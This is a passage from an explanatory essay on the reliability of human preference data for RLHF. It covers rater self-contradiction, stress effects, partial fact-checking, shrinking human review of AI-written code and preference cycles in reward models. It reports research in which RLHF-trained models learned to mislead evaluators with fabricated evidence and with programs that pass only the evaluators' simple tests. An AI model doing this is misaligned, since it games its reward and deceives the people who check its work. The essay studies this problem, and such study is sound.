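In PluriHarms nobody rated the same prompt twice, so the prompts in every pair differ at least in wording. The 673 pairs of scores come from seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that three of these pairs asked for the same thing in different words, and that in the other four, one prompt was more harmful. For example, they expected a request for a story about animal abuse to score higher if it asked for more graphic detail. About 106 of the 240 gaps between scores ran in the direction they expected, so by the researchers' standard those raters were right to give different scores.

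The three equivalent pairs provide better evidence. Raters' scores for them differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases, but not always for the same reason:

| Pair | Average scores | Raters more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| Degrees held by Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5% |
| How to reverse-engineer an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22% |
| How to override a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24% |

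On the app prompts, individual raters changed their scores a lot, but about as much in one direction as in the other, so the averages barely moved. Averaging over many raters would remove this kind of inconsistency, but not the 15-point gap between the two reactor prompts, which most likely reflects something that many raters noticed. The first prompt asks how to "rapidly increase reactivity, ignoring alarms", while the second asks how to maximise power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. Ghafouri and colleagues treat the difference as only a matter of wording, but a rater might reasonably think the first sounds more like sabotage.

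### How many ratings are non-attitudes?

To find out why raters contradicted themselves, Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed the 136 PRISM pairs to 44 in which the prompt, answer and model were all the same. They classified 25 of these (57%) as non-attitudes because they could see no plausible basis for a preference. They attributed another 14 to preferences that raters had constructed on the spot, as people do in laboratory experiments when they weigh different attributes on different occasions. One rater scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four cases looked like confusion about the task, and one looked like a real but unsettled opinion.

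The 57% is the share of non-attitudes among the 44 cases that had already met the 15-point standard for inconsistency, not among all ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues do not say how many identical answers received similar scores. The 25 non-attitudes make up less than 4% of the 683 similar pairs. If each pair of scores counts as a case, the greeting with three scores accounts for three cases by itself.

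The labels also depend on the researchers' judgement of which content can support a preference. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, and none of the 18 cases involving opinions, values or writing tasks. They take this as a sign that the categories are meaningful, but the pattern largely follows from how they defined a non-attitude. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently, and that a non-attitude and a very unstable preference can look the same to an observer.

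A slip of the hand could also produce these contradictions. Four of the nine PRISM examples that Ghafouri and colleagues describe include a score of exactly 50. If the rating slider starts in the middle, the rater may never have set some of these scores. Some cases may also not involve a change over time. After the first exchange in a PRISM conversation, the rater sees two answers from the same model side by side, and the model may sometimes write the same text twice. Ghafouri and colleagues respond to the concern about inattention by saying that contradictions persist among raters who pass attention checks, but they give no figures.

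### Are inconsistent raters more lenient?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that random errors do not cancel out, because more inconsistent PluriHarms raters scored prompts as less harmful. When they split the raters into two halves by inconsistency, the halves' average scores differed by 13 points. Across raters, the correlation between inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65.

"Inconsistency" here instead means how much a rater's scores vary within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, compared with how much they vary across randomly chosen prompts. But prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Suppose a theme contains five prompts about weapons, two of which ask only about history. One rater scores all five at 90. Another scores the two history prompts at 20 and the rest at 90. If their scores on other themes vary equally, the second rater counts as more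 inconsistent, although she never contradicted herself and may have read the prompts more carefully. She is also more lenient, with an average of 62 instead of 90.

This could explain at least part of the correlation. The results also suggest that inconsistency in this sense depends more on the theme than on the rater. In Ghafouri and colleagues' statistical model, differences between themes accounted for about half of the unexplained variance and differences between raters for about a ninth. Age, education, politics and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so a company could not use them to screen out inconsistent raters.

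Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. They repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and checked whether most of them scored it above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of raters changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so removing the inconsistent half changed about 11% of verdicts. The reported 18.6% may come from adding the two counts, which gives 28 prompts, or 18.7%.

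Even 11% would be a lot if inconsistency were the only cause, but removing any half of the raters would change some verdicts, especially on prompts with average scores near 50. Ghafouri and colleagues do not report how many verdicts changed when they removed a random half. The 13-point difference also overstates the effect of filtering, because it compares the two halves with each other. Removing one half would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

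### Can a better model of noise absorb the contradictions?

A defender of utility can accept that raters contradict themselves and model the contradictions as noise. Some statistical models estimate a separate reliability for each rater, and an analyst could do the same for each kind of content. Greetings would then get a reliability near zero, and their scores would have almost no influence on the reward model.

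Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models could fit the data, but object that different causes of inconsistency need different remedies. They say developers should discard non-attitudes, ask better questions where raters construct their preferences, and repair the software where raters misunderstand the task. They also argue that ordinary noise models cannot easily handle errors that lean towards leniency.

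The second argument is weak for the comparisons that RLHF mostly uses. If a rater is equally lenient towards two answers, her leniency cancels out when she compares them. For single scores, an analyst can estimate each rater's leniency and subtract it. Leniency causes more trouble if it varies with the content, such as when a rater overlooks harm only in technical prompts.

The first argument is stronger, because the same choices can support different conclusions. Suppose raters choose A over B half the time. If they read both answers and found them equally good, the reward model should learn to give A and B equal scores. If they had no opinion, it should learn nothing about the two answers. The company could not distinguish these cases by collecting more choices between A and B. As with incomplete preferences, it would help to correct a typing error in A and ask again, because only raters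 who had found the answers equally good should now tend to prefer A.

Both sides therefore need data that most rating projects do not collect. Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms because in more widely used datasets, the same person rarely rates the same answer twice. In a 2023 review of research on labelled text, Gavin Abercrombie, Verena Rieser and Dirk Hovy found that researchers often report how much annotators agree with each other but rarely how much they agree with themselves.

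### What a repeat test should measure

Ghafouri and colleagues propose repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between so that she is less likely to remember her first answer. If five raters each judge 2,000 items, repeating 5% adds 500 ratings. At 50 cents each, these would add $250 to a budget of $5,000.

They would treat a rater who agrees with herself about half the time on two-way choices as probably having no preferences. Their formal framework assumes that a rater with a genuine preference will almost always repeat her answer. That is too strict for random utility models, in which a real but weak preference produces many reversals. In the Bradley-Terry model, a rater repeats her choice this often:

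| Difference in utility | Chooses the better answer | Makes the same choice twice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 61% |
| 2 | 88% | 79% |
| 3 | 95% | 91% |

A rater with a weak preference is therefore hard to distinguish from one with none. They suggest repeating at least 15 to 20 items per rater. With 20, chance alone would typically move a rater's agreement rate by about 11 percentage points, as much as the difference between the first two rows. With 100, the number in their cost example, it would move by about 5 points.

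Low agreement may also reflect which pairs a rater got. If the company gives her mostly close pairs, she will contradict herself more often than an equally careful colleague with easy ones. A fair comparison would give both the same repeated pairs.

High agreement between a rater's repeated answers does not show that she understood the instructions as the company intended. Ghafouri and colleagues describe raters who interpret "helpful" differently, so that one rewards information, another emotional support and a third practical steps. Each could give the same answers every time, and each would have her own utility function, but at most one of these functions would measure what the company meant by helpful. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore recommend interviewing some raters about how they understand the instructions.

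### Raters whose state changes

A rater's settled preferences may also shift with her mood or fatigue. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters under sustained stress, for example from reading about abuse or self-harm, may come to favour answers that offer immediate emotional reassurance. They propose a method of auditing for this effect but report no data from raters. Most of the public evidence on stress in this kind of work concerns content moderators, and much less is known about people who compare AI answers.

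In their model, a rater's utility for an answer depends on her state. She may have a coherent utility function when rested and a different one when distressed. A single function fitted to all her choices would blend the two in proportions that depend on her working conditions.

Averaging over more raters would not remove the effect if their states shifted in the same direction. Suppose that raters choose A over B half the time when they are rested and 65% of the time under stress, and that 20% of comparisons come from stressed raters. A then wins 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 65% = 53% of the time, however many comparisons the company collects. A Bradley-Terry model would score A about 0.12 higher than B. Reinforcement learning could then enlarge this advantage, depending on how far developers let the language model move from its starting point.

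Shared working conditions also make raters' errors similar, which is a separate problem. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider 1,000 raters who work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between judgements within a group. These raters would provide only as much information as about 48 independent ones. The correlation would not change the average shift of three percentage points, but would make it harder to measure. All these numbers are illustrative, since nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF raters.

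Repeating items within an hour would probably miss a change in the rater's state, because the rater might be equally tired both times. A company could instead repeat comparisons at the start and end of a shift, or before and after a batch of distressing material. A consistent shift towards reassuring answers would support the hypothesis, whereas changes in both directions would look more like noise. Without repeats, a company can look for drift over a session in its existing records, but it has to allow for changes in the topics, the instructions and the models that wrote the answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say their hypothesis would be weakened if choices were stable after these adjustments.

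Finding drift would not tell the company which state gives the better judgement. A rater who has just read several messages from people in crisis may be too upset to notice that a comforting answer contains bad advice. She may also understand better than a rested colleague why someone in crisis needs comfort first. The company could tell from her choices in the two states that her utility function had changed, but it would have to show her both sets of choices and ask which she endorses.

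Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's planned pilot study would measure emotional reassurance in the answers of three versions of Tulu 3, an openly available AI model, from successive stages of its training. It would not involve raters. Another AI model, GPT-4o, supplied the preference ratings for the middle stage, so any increase in reassurance at that stage would not show that stress had changed a human rater's judgement.

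## Studies of people judging long or hard-to-check answers

A rater has to search within a long answer, and does so by checking some of its parts until the verdict seems clear. A satisficer choosing from a menu searches in a similar way, but looks at whole options and stops when one is good enough.

Suppose some tax advice makes 20 factual claims, 2 of them false, and the rater checks 5 claims at random. She misses both false claims with probability (15/20) × (14/19), or about 55%, so she finds at least one about 45% of the time. To raise that to at least 90%, she would have to check 14 claims.

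Suppose she compares this advice with an answer that has no false claims, checks five claims in each, and tosses a coin if she finds nothing wrong. She picks the better answer about 72% of the time. Random checking adds noise to her choices, but a large group of such raters would still favour the better answer overall.

Raters probably check what is easy to check, and if so, adding more raters does not correct for what they miss. Suppose a rater thinks a wrong tax threshold is ten times as bad as a formatting mistake, but notices 90% of formatting mistakes and only 9% of wrong thresholds. Both kinds of mistake then lower an answer's rating by the same amount on average (1 × 0.9 and 10 × 0.09). A utility function fitted to her verdicts would give them equal weight, even though she considers wrong thresholds much worse.

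Checking facts is slow. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), 22 people used software tools to check an article based on data. They chose which claims to investigate and reached an average of 6 verdicts in 24 minutes, or one every four minutes. The unfamiliar tools may have slowed them down, but at a similar speed, a rater with four minutes for two pieces of tax advice could check only a claim or two.

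Raters seem to know which qualities they can judge. Participants who scored answers from healthcare chatbots for *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) said accuracy was hard to assess, even when the researchers asked only for a general impression. They felt more confident about clarity, relevance and conciseness. They still penalised missing information and subtle factual errors more than AI judges did.

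### Trusting a source that is usually right

A rater can also save effort by relying on the reputation of whoever wrote the answer. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 online participants four questions each, with two possible answers per question, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants answered once alone, then questioned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and answered again, spending about seven minutes on each question. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. The researchers had picked the questions so that the model's direct answer was right for exactly three of the four.

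Participants were right 55% of the time before they consulted the model and 71% afterwards. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had always copied the model's direct answer. When that answer was wrong, only 72 of their 192 final answers were right, and the other 62% matched the model's.

Checking contributed little to 20 of the 72 successes, because the model gave the correct answer during the conversation, although it had given the wrong one when the researchers prepared the questions. But in 40 others, the participant caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer by asking about it in different ways.

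Offering half the participants a chance of a £6 bonus made no significant difference. This was a weak test of whether effort helps, because the bonus depended on whether GPT-3.5 improved when it imitated the participant's questioning, and nobody met the target.

### Reviewing code written by AI

Software companies face a version of this problem because AI systems can now write code faster than people can read it. A developer who wants to change a program usually submits a pull request, a set of proposed changes that colleagues review before merging it into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 196,212 pull requests and 802 developers at one software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer.

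By April 2026, the company's developers were submitting 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them. Over the study period, review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
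| Reviewed by an AI system | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. This suggests that each reviewer had a fixed amount of attention and gave less of it to the extra work. But a reviewer who approves without comment may also have read the code carefully and found nothing to say.

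After adjusting for size, pull requests labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments and spent about 20% longer in review than others by the same author in the same month. Reviewers therefore did not treat AI-written code more casually, and the thinner reviews seem to come from reviewers' total workload.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes similar pressures in other organisations, where heavier workloads can lead to fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews. Some companies have abandoned human review, including the software company StrongDM, which instructs its AI agents that people must not review the code.

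He and colleagues describe the share of pull requests that developers merged at the company they studied as essentially flat, although a footnote gives a fall from 91% to 85%. The merge rate cannot show whether code quality fell, because a merge records only the reviewers' verdict, which may be wrong. If reviewers approved everything, the rate would be 100% however bad the code was.

Reverts, which undo an earlier change, are better evidence because they come after the review. They fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. But someone has to notice a defect before developers revert the change. They would revert 5 changes in 100 if 10 were defective and they found half of those, but also if 15 were defective and they found a third. Developers who have read less of the code may well find fewer of its defects.

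He and colleagues also found that, in the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature to the same collection of code. They take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but caution that merge and revert rates miss defects, service failures and code that is hard to maintain. The revert rate could stay flat despite such problems, and the AI reviewers may also have helped keep it flat by catching some of what people no longer looked for.

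### Tone and length

The company's records could not show which defects reviewers had missed. Researchers can measure this if they check a sample of the same material more carefully themselves. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hidden instructions told the models to sound authoritative in some cases and cautious in others. Crowdworkers then marked which answers contained factual errors, and the researchers did the same for a smaller sample. Leaving out answers in which the model refused the request, the results were:

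| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers marked a factual error | Researchers marked a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers and the researchers ranked the three kinds of answer in opposite orders of accuracy. A utility function fitted to the crowdworkers' marks would rate the authoritative answers highest for accuracy, although the researchers found the most errors in them. The researchers' order is less certain than their percentages suggest, because these correspond to about 6 errors in 48 cautious answers and 14 in 57 authoritative ones. The researchers also knew what they were testing. But chance is very unlikely to explain why the crowdworkers marked so few errors in the authoritative answers.

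Carelessness does not explain it well either. In a related experiment, when one of the two answers belonged to a different request, crowdworkers rated it below the other more than 97% of the time. A lack of time is a more plausible explanation. Crowdworkers had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but they were paid 60 pence for checking a pair of answers for errors. The typical worker earned over £13 an hour, which implies they spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error.

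Hosking and colleagues also compared the error marks with overall quality scores from a separate group of crowdworkers. Refusing to answer lowered the score most, while factual errors and misstatements of the request lowered it much less. Partial checking would produce this pattern, because refusals are easy to spot. But the comparison probably understates how much people care about factual errors, since the crowdworkers who marked the errors missed so many.

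Length is even easier to see than tone. The crowdworkers preferred longer answers until the answers began to repeat themselves. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of the apparent progress from RLHF came from length. Training a model on one dataset of people's choices between answers to general questions increased its average answer from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words) and raised its average score from the reward model by 0.82. Among answers of similar length, the score rose by only 0.02.

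The result varied between datasets. For technical questions, where the preferences came from users' votes on a website, about half of the improvement remained among answers of similar length.

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a rule that rewarded only closeness to a target length. On the general questions, AI judges standing in for people preferred the resulting answers to the original model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF. The judges may themselves favour long answers, so the experiment does not show that people would have preferred these answers as often. The people in this dataset favoured longer answers only slightly, so much of the dependence on length must have arisen when the reward model turned their choices into scores.

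### Evaluators with three or ten minutes

If raters check only part of an answer, a model trained on their judgements may improve only that part. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with human evaluators on tasks whose correct answers were known. In the first task, a model answered a question about a long passage, choosing between two possible answers and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five people with experience of this kind of reading had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second task, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether a model's program was correct, and they could run it on their own inputs.

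The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read, so the evaluators had to judge each argument from a fraction of the text. Earlier researchers had determined the right answer by asking three to five people with no time limit. The experiment therefore comes close to measuring the gap between hurried judgement and what people would endorse with more time, although the hurried and unhurried judgements came from different people.

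Wen and colleagues compared models before and after RLHF. For the passages, they tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers.

| Task | Wrong outputs approved, before and after RLHF | All verdicts that were wrong, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model for this task | 41% → 65% | 43% → 59% |
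| Passages, general reward model | 47% → 70% | 41% → 48% |
| Programs | 30% → 48% | 31% → 46% |

The evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more outputs after RLHF, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. With the first reward model, their verdicts became less accurate than chance. They used the full three minutes on the passages both before and after RLHF and spent slightly longer on programs afterwards (558 seconds against 540), so they did not put in less effort.

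The programming task shows most clearly how a utility function can fit what is easy to check. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program, all with simple inputs. Wen and colleagues therefore rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. This score's correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the correlation between two evaluators (0.63). Actual correctness, which meant passing an average of 34 tests, predicted the verdicts less well, with a correlation of 0.49.

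After training, the model's incorrect programs could pass all of the three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, whereas its incorrect programs from before training typically failed the first. The later programs were also harder to read, so evaluators had to rely more on tests. In the passage task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers.

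Models trained on correctness instead of simulated approval misled evaluators far less often. This suggests that the reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general. The models were small by current standards, with about seven billion parameters each. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit or the evaluators' skill, so the experiment cannot show how much a longer limit would have reduced the problem.

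### Do aids make raters more accurate?

Researchers need material with known errors to test whether an aid makes raters more accurate. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) provides solutions with marked errors, and notes that even experts often struggle to verify AI-written solutions. Many studies measure only how much raters agree, which is a poor substitute for measuring accuracy when they all miss the same errors.

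For example, suppose 20% of answers contain a factual error, and each of two raters independently catches 20% of those errors and raises no false alarms. They agree on about 94% of the answers, mostly because neither notices anything wrong. They would score 0.93 out of 1 on Gwet's AC1, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, even though each misses 80% of the errors.

**Checklists and rubrics.** Hosking and colleagues gave crowdworkers a list of error types. In their first experiment, agreement measured by AC1 ranged from 0.64 for factual errors to 0.94 for refusals. In a later experiment with a similar list, however, crowdworkers marked factual errors in 4.3% of ordinary answers, while the researchers found them in 20.3%. The checklist did change what raters paid attention to, since those who checked for errors first gave overall scores that tracked the errors more closely than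 the scores of people without the list. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* recommends detailed rubrics with examples to make ratings consistent, and suggests leaving judgements of accuracy and safety to experts.

A company could split a judgement into parts by asking raters separate questions about different kinds of error. In *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (2022), workers who had passed a qualification test looked for two kinds of factual error in summaries. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), was 0.56 for extrinsic errors, which add information that is not in the source, but only 0.19 for intrinsic errors, which distort what the source contains. It was 0.53 for whether a summary had any factual error. The separate questions showed that workers disagreed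 more about intrinsic errors, but did not remove the disagreement. These figures also do not show which workers were right.

Low agreement also doesn't show why raters disagree. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowdworkers judged how AI assistants support their users' control over their own decisions. Agreement between one worker's scores and the average of the others, measured by alpha, was 0.32 on average. The OpenAI model o3 reached 0.58 with the workers' average. When the researchers read some of the disagreements between people and models, they tended to side with the models. They suspected that the workers had too little knowledge or time, but did not test this by varying either one.

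There is some evidence that written critiques improve accuracy. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) used exam questions with known answers. On maths questions from the Chinese university entrance exam, one AI model was right 46% of the time, and people who critiqued its answers were right 53% of the time. When people judged the AI's critiques of answers, they were right 56% of the time, compared with 48% for the critiques themselves. The percentages are consistent with a set of 128 questions, which would make these gains about 9 and 11 more correct answers. Chance could account for some of the improvement. On an English exam, judging critiques also took less time than answering the questions, about 15 minutes instead of 22.

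A critique can also make raters agree without making them more accurate. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a paper submitted to a machine-learning conference after reading the same AI-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the conference's reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The comparison covered only one paper, with no known correct score, so the closer agreement could mean that the critique was informative or that it steered all four people in the same direction. One of the four, who had gone back to the manuscript, warned that the critique might be biased.

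Showing both sides of the argument might prevent this. Recchia and colleagues had half of their participants read the model's arguments for each possible answer before questioning it. These participants moved less towards the model's usual answer. Their average shift would take someone from 50% to about 74%, compared with 83% for the other group. They were more accurate when the model was wrong, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly, and their stated probabilities were further from the truth on average. Reading a good argument for each side seems to have made them more sceptical of the model, but not much better at judging when it was wrong.

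Extra time helps a rater only if she uses it to look for what she missed. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, people read long answers by GPT-4 and then researched the claims online. They became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. Some participants also received guidance from GPT-4 on how to check its claims, but this did not help overall. People who expect an answer to be right may look for confirmation, which is easy to find when most of the answer is accurate.

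Wen and colleagues let evaluators say they were unsure, but the pay scheme discouraged it. An evaluator who claimed certainty about a program earned $9 if she was right and $1 if she was wrong. If she claimed to be 75% confident, she earned $4 or $2, and if she said she was unsure, she earned $2. An evaluator who had no idea could therefore expect $5 by claiming certainty but only $2 by saying she was unsure. For this reason, Wen and colleagues warn against reading the confidence levels as true probabilities. They also counted "unsure" as disapproval, so more honest answers would probably have reduced approval of both wrong and correct programs.

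People do abstain when there is no penalty for it. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, participants judged 15 of 133 claims to be unverifiable, although there were no known answers to show whether they were right to leave these claims open. If a company lets raters abstain and then drops the abstentions, the remaining judgements will mostly be about answers that were easy to check, and a utility function fitted to them will contain even less information about mistakes that are hard to find.

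## Fitting one score to the comparisons of many raters

A reward model learns from many raters at once, and their combined judgements can contradict each other even if no rater ever contradicts herself. Suppose three raters rank three pieces of tax advice from best to worst:

- Rater 1: A, B, C.
- Rater 2: B, C, A.
- Rater 3: C, A, B.

Each rater has a utility function, but raters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, raters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and raters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. The majority preferences form a cycle, known as the Condorcet paradox, so no set of scores can reproduce all of them. The adviser who always chose the nearest meeting place had the same three rankings, one for each day she taught.

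A cycle in pooled judgements is therefore no evidence that any rater is incoherent. Pooling can also hide a rater's incoherence. If two raters rank the answers A, B, C and a third rater's judgements form a cycle, the majority still ranks them A, B, C. To tell whether a cycle comes from one rater or from pooling, a company has to give the same rater all three pairs and record who made each judgement.

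### What no single score can fit

Suppose a large pool of raters is split evenly between the three rankings, so that each answer beats the next one two times in three. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use these win rates to show what happens when a company fits a Bradley-Terry model. The odds are 2 to 1 in each comparison, so the log-odds are ln 2, or about 0.69. The scores would have to satisfy

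u(A) − u(B) = ln 2, u(B) − u(C) = ln 2, u(C) − u(A) = ln 2.

The left-hand sides add up to 0 and the right-hand sides to 3 ln 2, or about 2.08, so the equations can't all hold. The best fit gives all three answers the same score, which predicts a 50% win rate for every pair.

This conflict arises only if the reward model can distinguish the answers. The model turns each answer into a list of numbers, called a representation or embedding, and computes a score from that list, so answers with the same representation get the same score. In Dong and colleagues' example, answers have two yes-or-no features. A has only the first, B has only the second, and C has both. If the representation includes only the first feature, A and C get the same score, and the model predicts that each beats the other half the time, although C wins two times in three. If the representation includes both features, the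 model can distinguish all three answers, but no scores fit the cycle.

Dong and colleagues measure how badly a reward model predicts raters' choices, and subtract the loss of an ideal model that knows every win rate. They prove that the remaining excess loss is the sum of two parts:

- The *embedding loss* is the cost of replacing the true win rates with averages over answers that the representation cannot distinguish.
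- The *agreement cost* is the cost of the gap between those averages and the win rates that the scores predict.

For comparisons between different answers in the example, the best scores give these results:

| The representation includes | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first feature only | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |
| Both features | 0 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

With only the first feature, A and C count as the same kind of answer. A beats B two times in three and C beats B one time in three, so on average this kind of answer beats B half the time, and equal scores fit that average perfectly. Adding the second feature separates A from C and reveals the cycle.

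A finer representation averages over fewer answers, so it cannot increase the embedding loss. It can increase the agreement cost, but only if the win rates it reveals don't fit a single score. If A beat C 80% of the time instead of losing to it, the odds of 4 to 1 would equal the product of the odds along the chain (2 × 2), and a reward model with both features would have no excess loss.

The agreement cost can be positive even without a cycle. For example, no Bradley-Terry scores fit the earlier chain of win rates (70%, 70% and 75%).

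Dong and colleagues tested their theory on simulated data and three sets of human judgements: ratings of jokes (Jester), rankings of types of sushi (Sushi), and comparisons of AI answers in conversations (MT-Bench). In all three human datasets, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the representation became more detailed. Jester and Sushi are especially informative about pooling because the researchers derived each person's comparisons from her own ratings or ranking, so no individual could have a cycle. MT-Bench is the closest to RLHF, but if few people judged each pair, chance alone could make the pooled win rates hard to fit.

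They also report that the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail, and suggest that the richest representation may not be the best. This does not follow from the split itself, because a reward model that can distinguish A from C can still give them the same score. For a fixed set of comparisons, a finer representation therefore cannot raise the lowest achievable total. If a measured total does rise, something else must be the cause, such as training that stopped before reaching the best scores. Dong and colleagues' theoretical bound also limits how far apart the scores can be, and these limits change with the representation.

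### How often majorities form cycles

With three answers, cycles are fairly rare. If three raters each pick one of the six possible rankings at random, 12 of the 216 combinations produce a cycle, or about 5.6%. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, got about 6% in a simulation that instead randomized the share of raters who held each ranking.

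A cycle becomes more likely as the number of answers grows. If 30 answers are divided into 10 separate groups of three, and three raters rank all 30 at random, each group has an independent 5.6% chance of containing a cycle, so the chance of at least one is 1 − (17/18)¹⁰, or about 44%. With 300 answers it is more than 99%. These figures are lower bounds, because they ignore cycles among answers from different groups.

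Liu and colleagues prove more generally that, for any fixed number of raters from three upwards, the chance of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of answers grows. Dong and colleagues misdescribe this result as being about a growing number of raters. The theorem assumes that raters choose their rankings independently, either with every ranking equally likely or from a version of Luce's model. In that version, each answer has a weight, and a rater prefers an answer of weight 2 to one of weight 1 two times in three. The weights must stay within fixed limits, so no answer can be overwhelmingly better than the others.

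Under the same model, adding raters can remove cycles. If the answers have different weights, then with enough raters the majority will favour the answer with the higher weight in each pair, so the weights are a utility function for the majority.

In RLHF, raters usually compare only a few answers to each request, but the reward model has to score anything the language model might write. If the theorem's assumptions are roughly right, there is likely to be a cycle somewhere among all those possible answers, even if there is none among the few that raters compare. The theorem does not give the number of majority verdicts that the best single score would contradict. With three raters who rank at random, only about one in 18 trios of answers forms a cycle, however many answers there are.

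### What the fitted score measures

A Bradley-Terry model produces scores even when the comparisons contain cycles. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that these scores rank answers by Borda count, which is an answer's average win rate against all the others. Their theorem assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair is compared equally often, and that the reward model can give each answer any score.

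At the best fit, each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. If A has a higher score than B, the model predicts that A does better than B against every other answer and that A beats B more than half the time. So A must have more wins in total than B.

The Borda count can disagree with the majority even when there is no cycle. Suppose 60% of raters rank the answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A:

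| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A majority prefers A to each of the other answers, and scores of 3, 2 and 1 for A, B and C would match every majority preference. But the Bradley-Terry model puts B first because B always beats C. It predicts that B beats A about 58% of the time, although B actually loses 60% of their comparisons. If the company had left C out, A would have scored higher than B. So the order of two answers can depend on which other answers the raters compared, even if nobody's preferences change.

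This also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% who like A best falsely reported that they prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would come first. Raters without a stake in the result have little reason to do this, but users of a product may have a stake.

Comparisons also don't record how much people care. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot that advises students on college admissions learns from their feedback whether to mention a grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% of students have high incomes, find the information a slight nuisance and each lose 1 unit of utility, while the other 20% gain 10 units each. Mentioning the grant raises average utility by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, but it loses 80% of comparisons, so the reward model learns to leave it out. If the poorer students gained only 1 unit each, the comparisons would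 be the same, but leaving the grant out would be better on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

"Hidden context" is anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as her income, her mood or the instructions she was following. To detect it, researchers trained a reward model to estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. They tested this on an Anthropic dataset in which raters judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. In one version of the method, the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness half and 77% for the harmlessness half, but only 53% when the researchers combined the halves without marking which comparisons came from which.

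Scoring each answer by the bottom of its range can also make a reward model less likely to favour harmful answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above a safe one 25% of the time. Using the bottom of the range reduced this to 13% in the better of two versions. Accuracy at picking the more helpful answer to harmless requests fell only from 68% to 66%. The method still gives each answer one number, but it gives lower scores to answers on which the two standards conflict.

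### Why pairs can hide different types of rater

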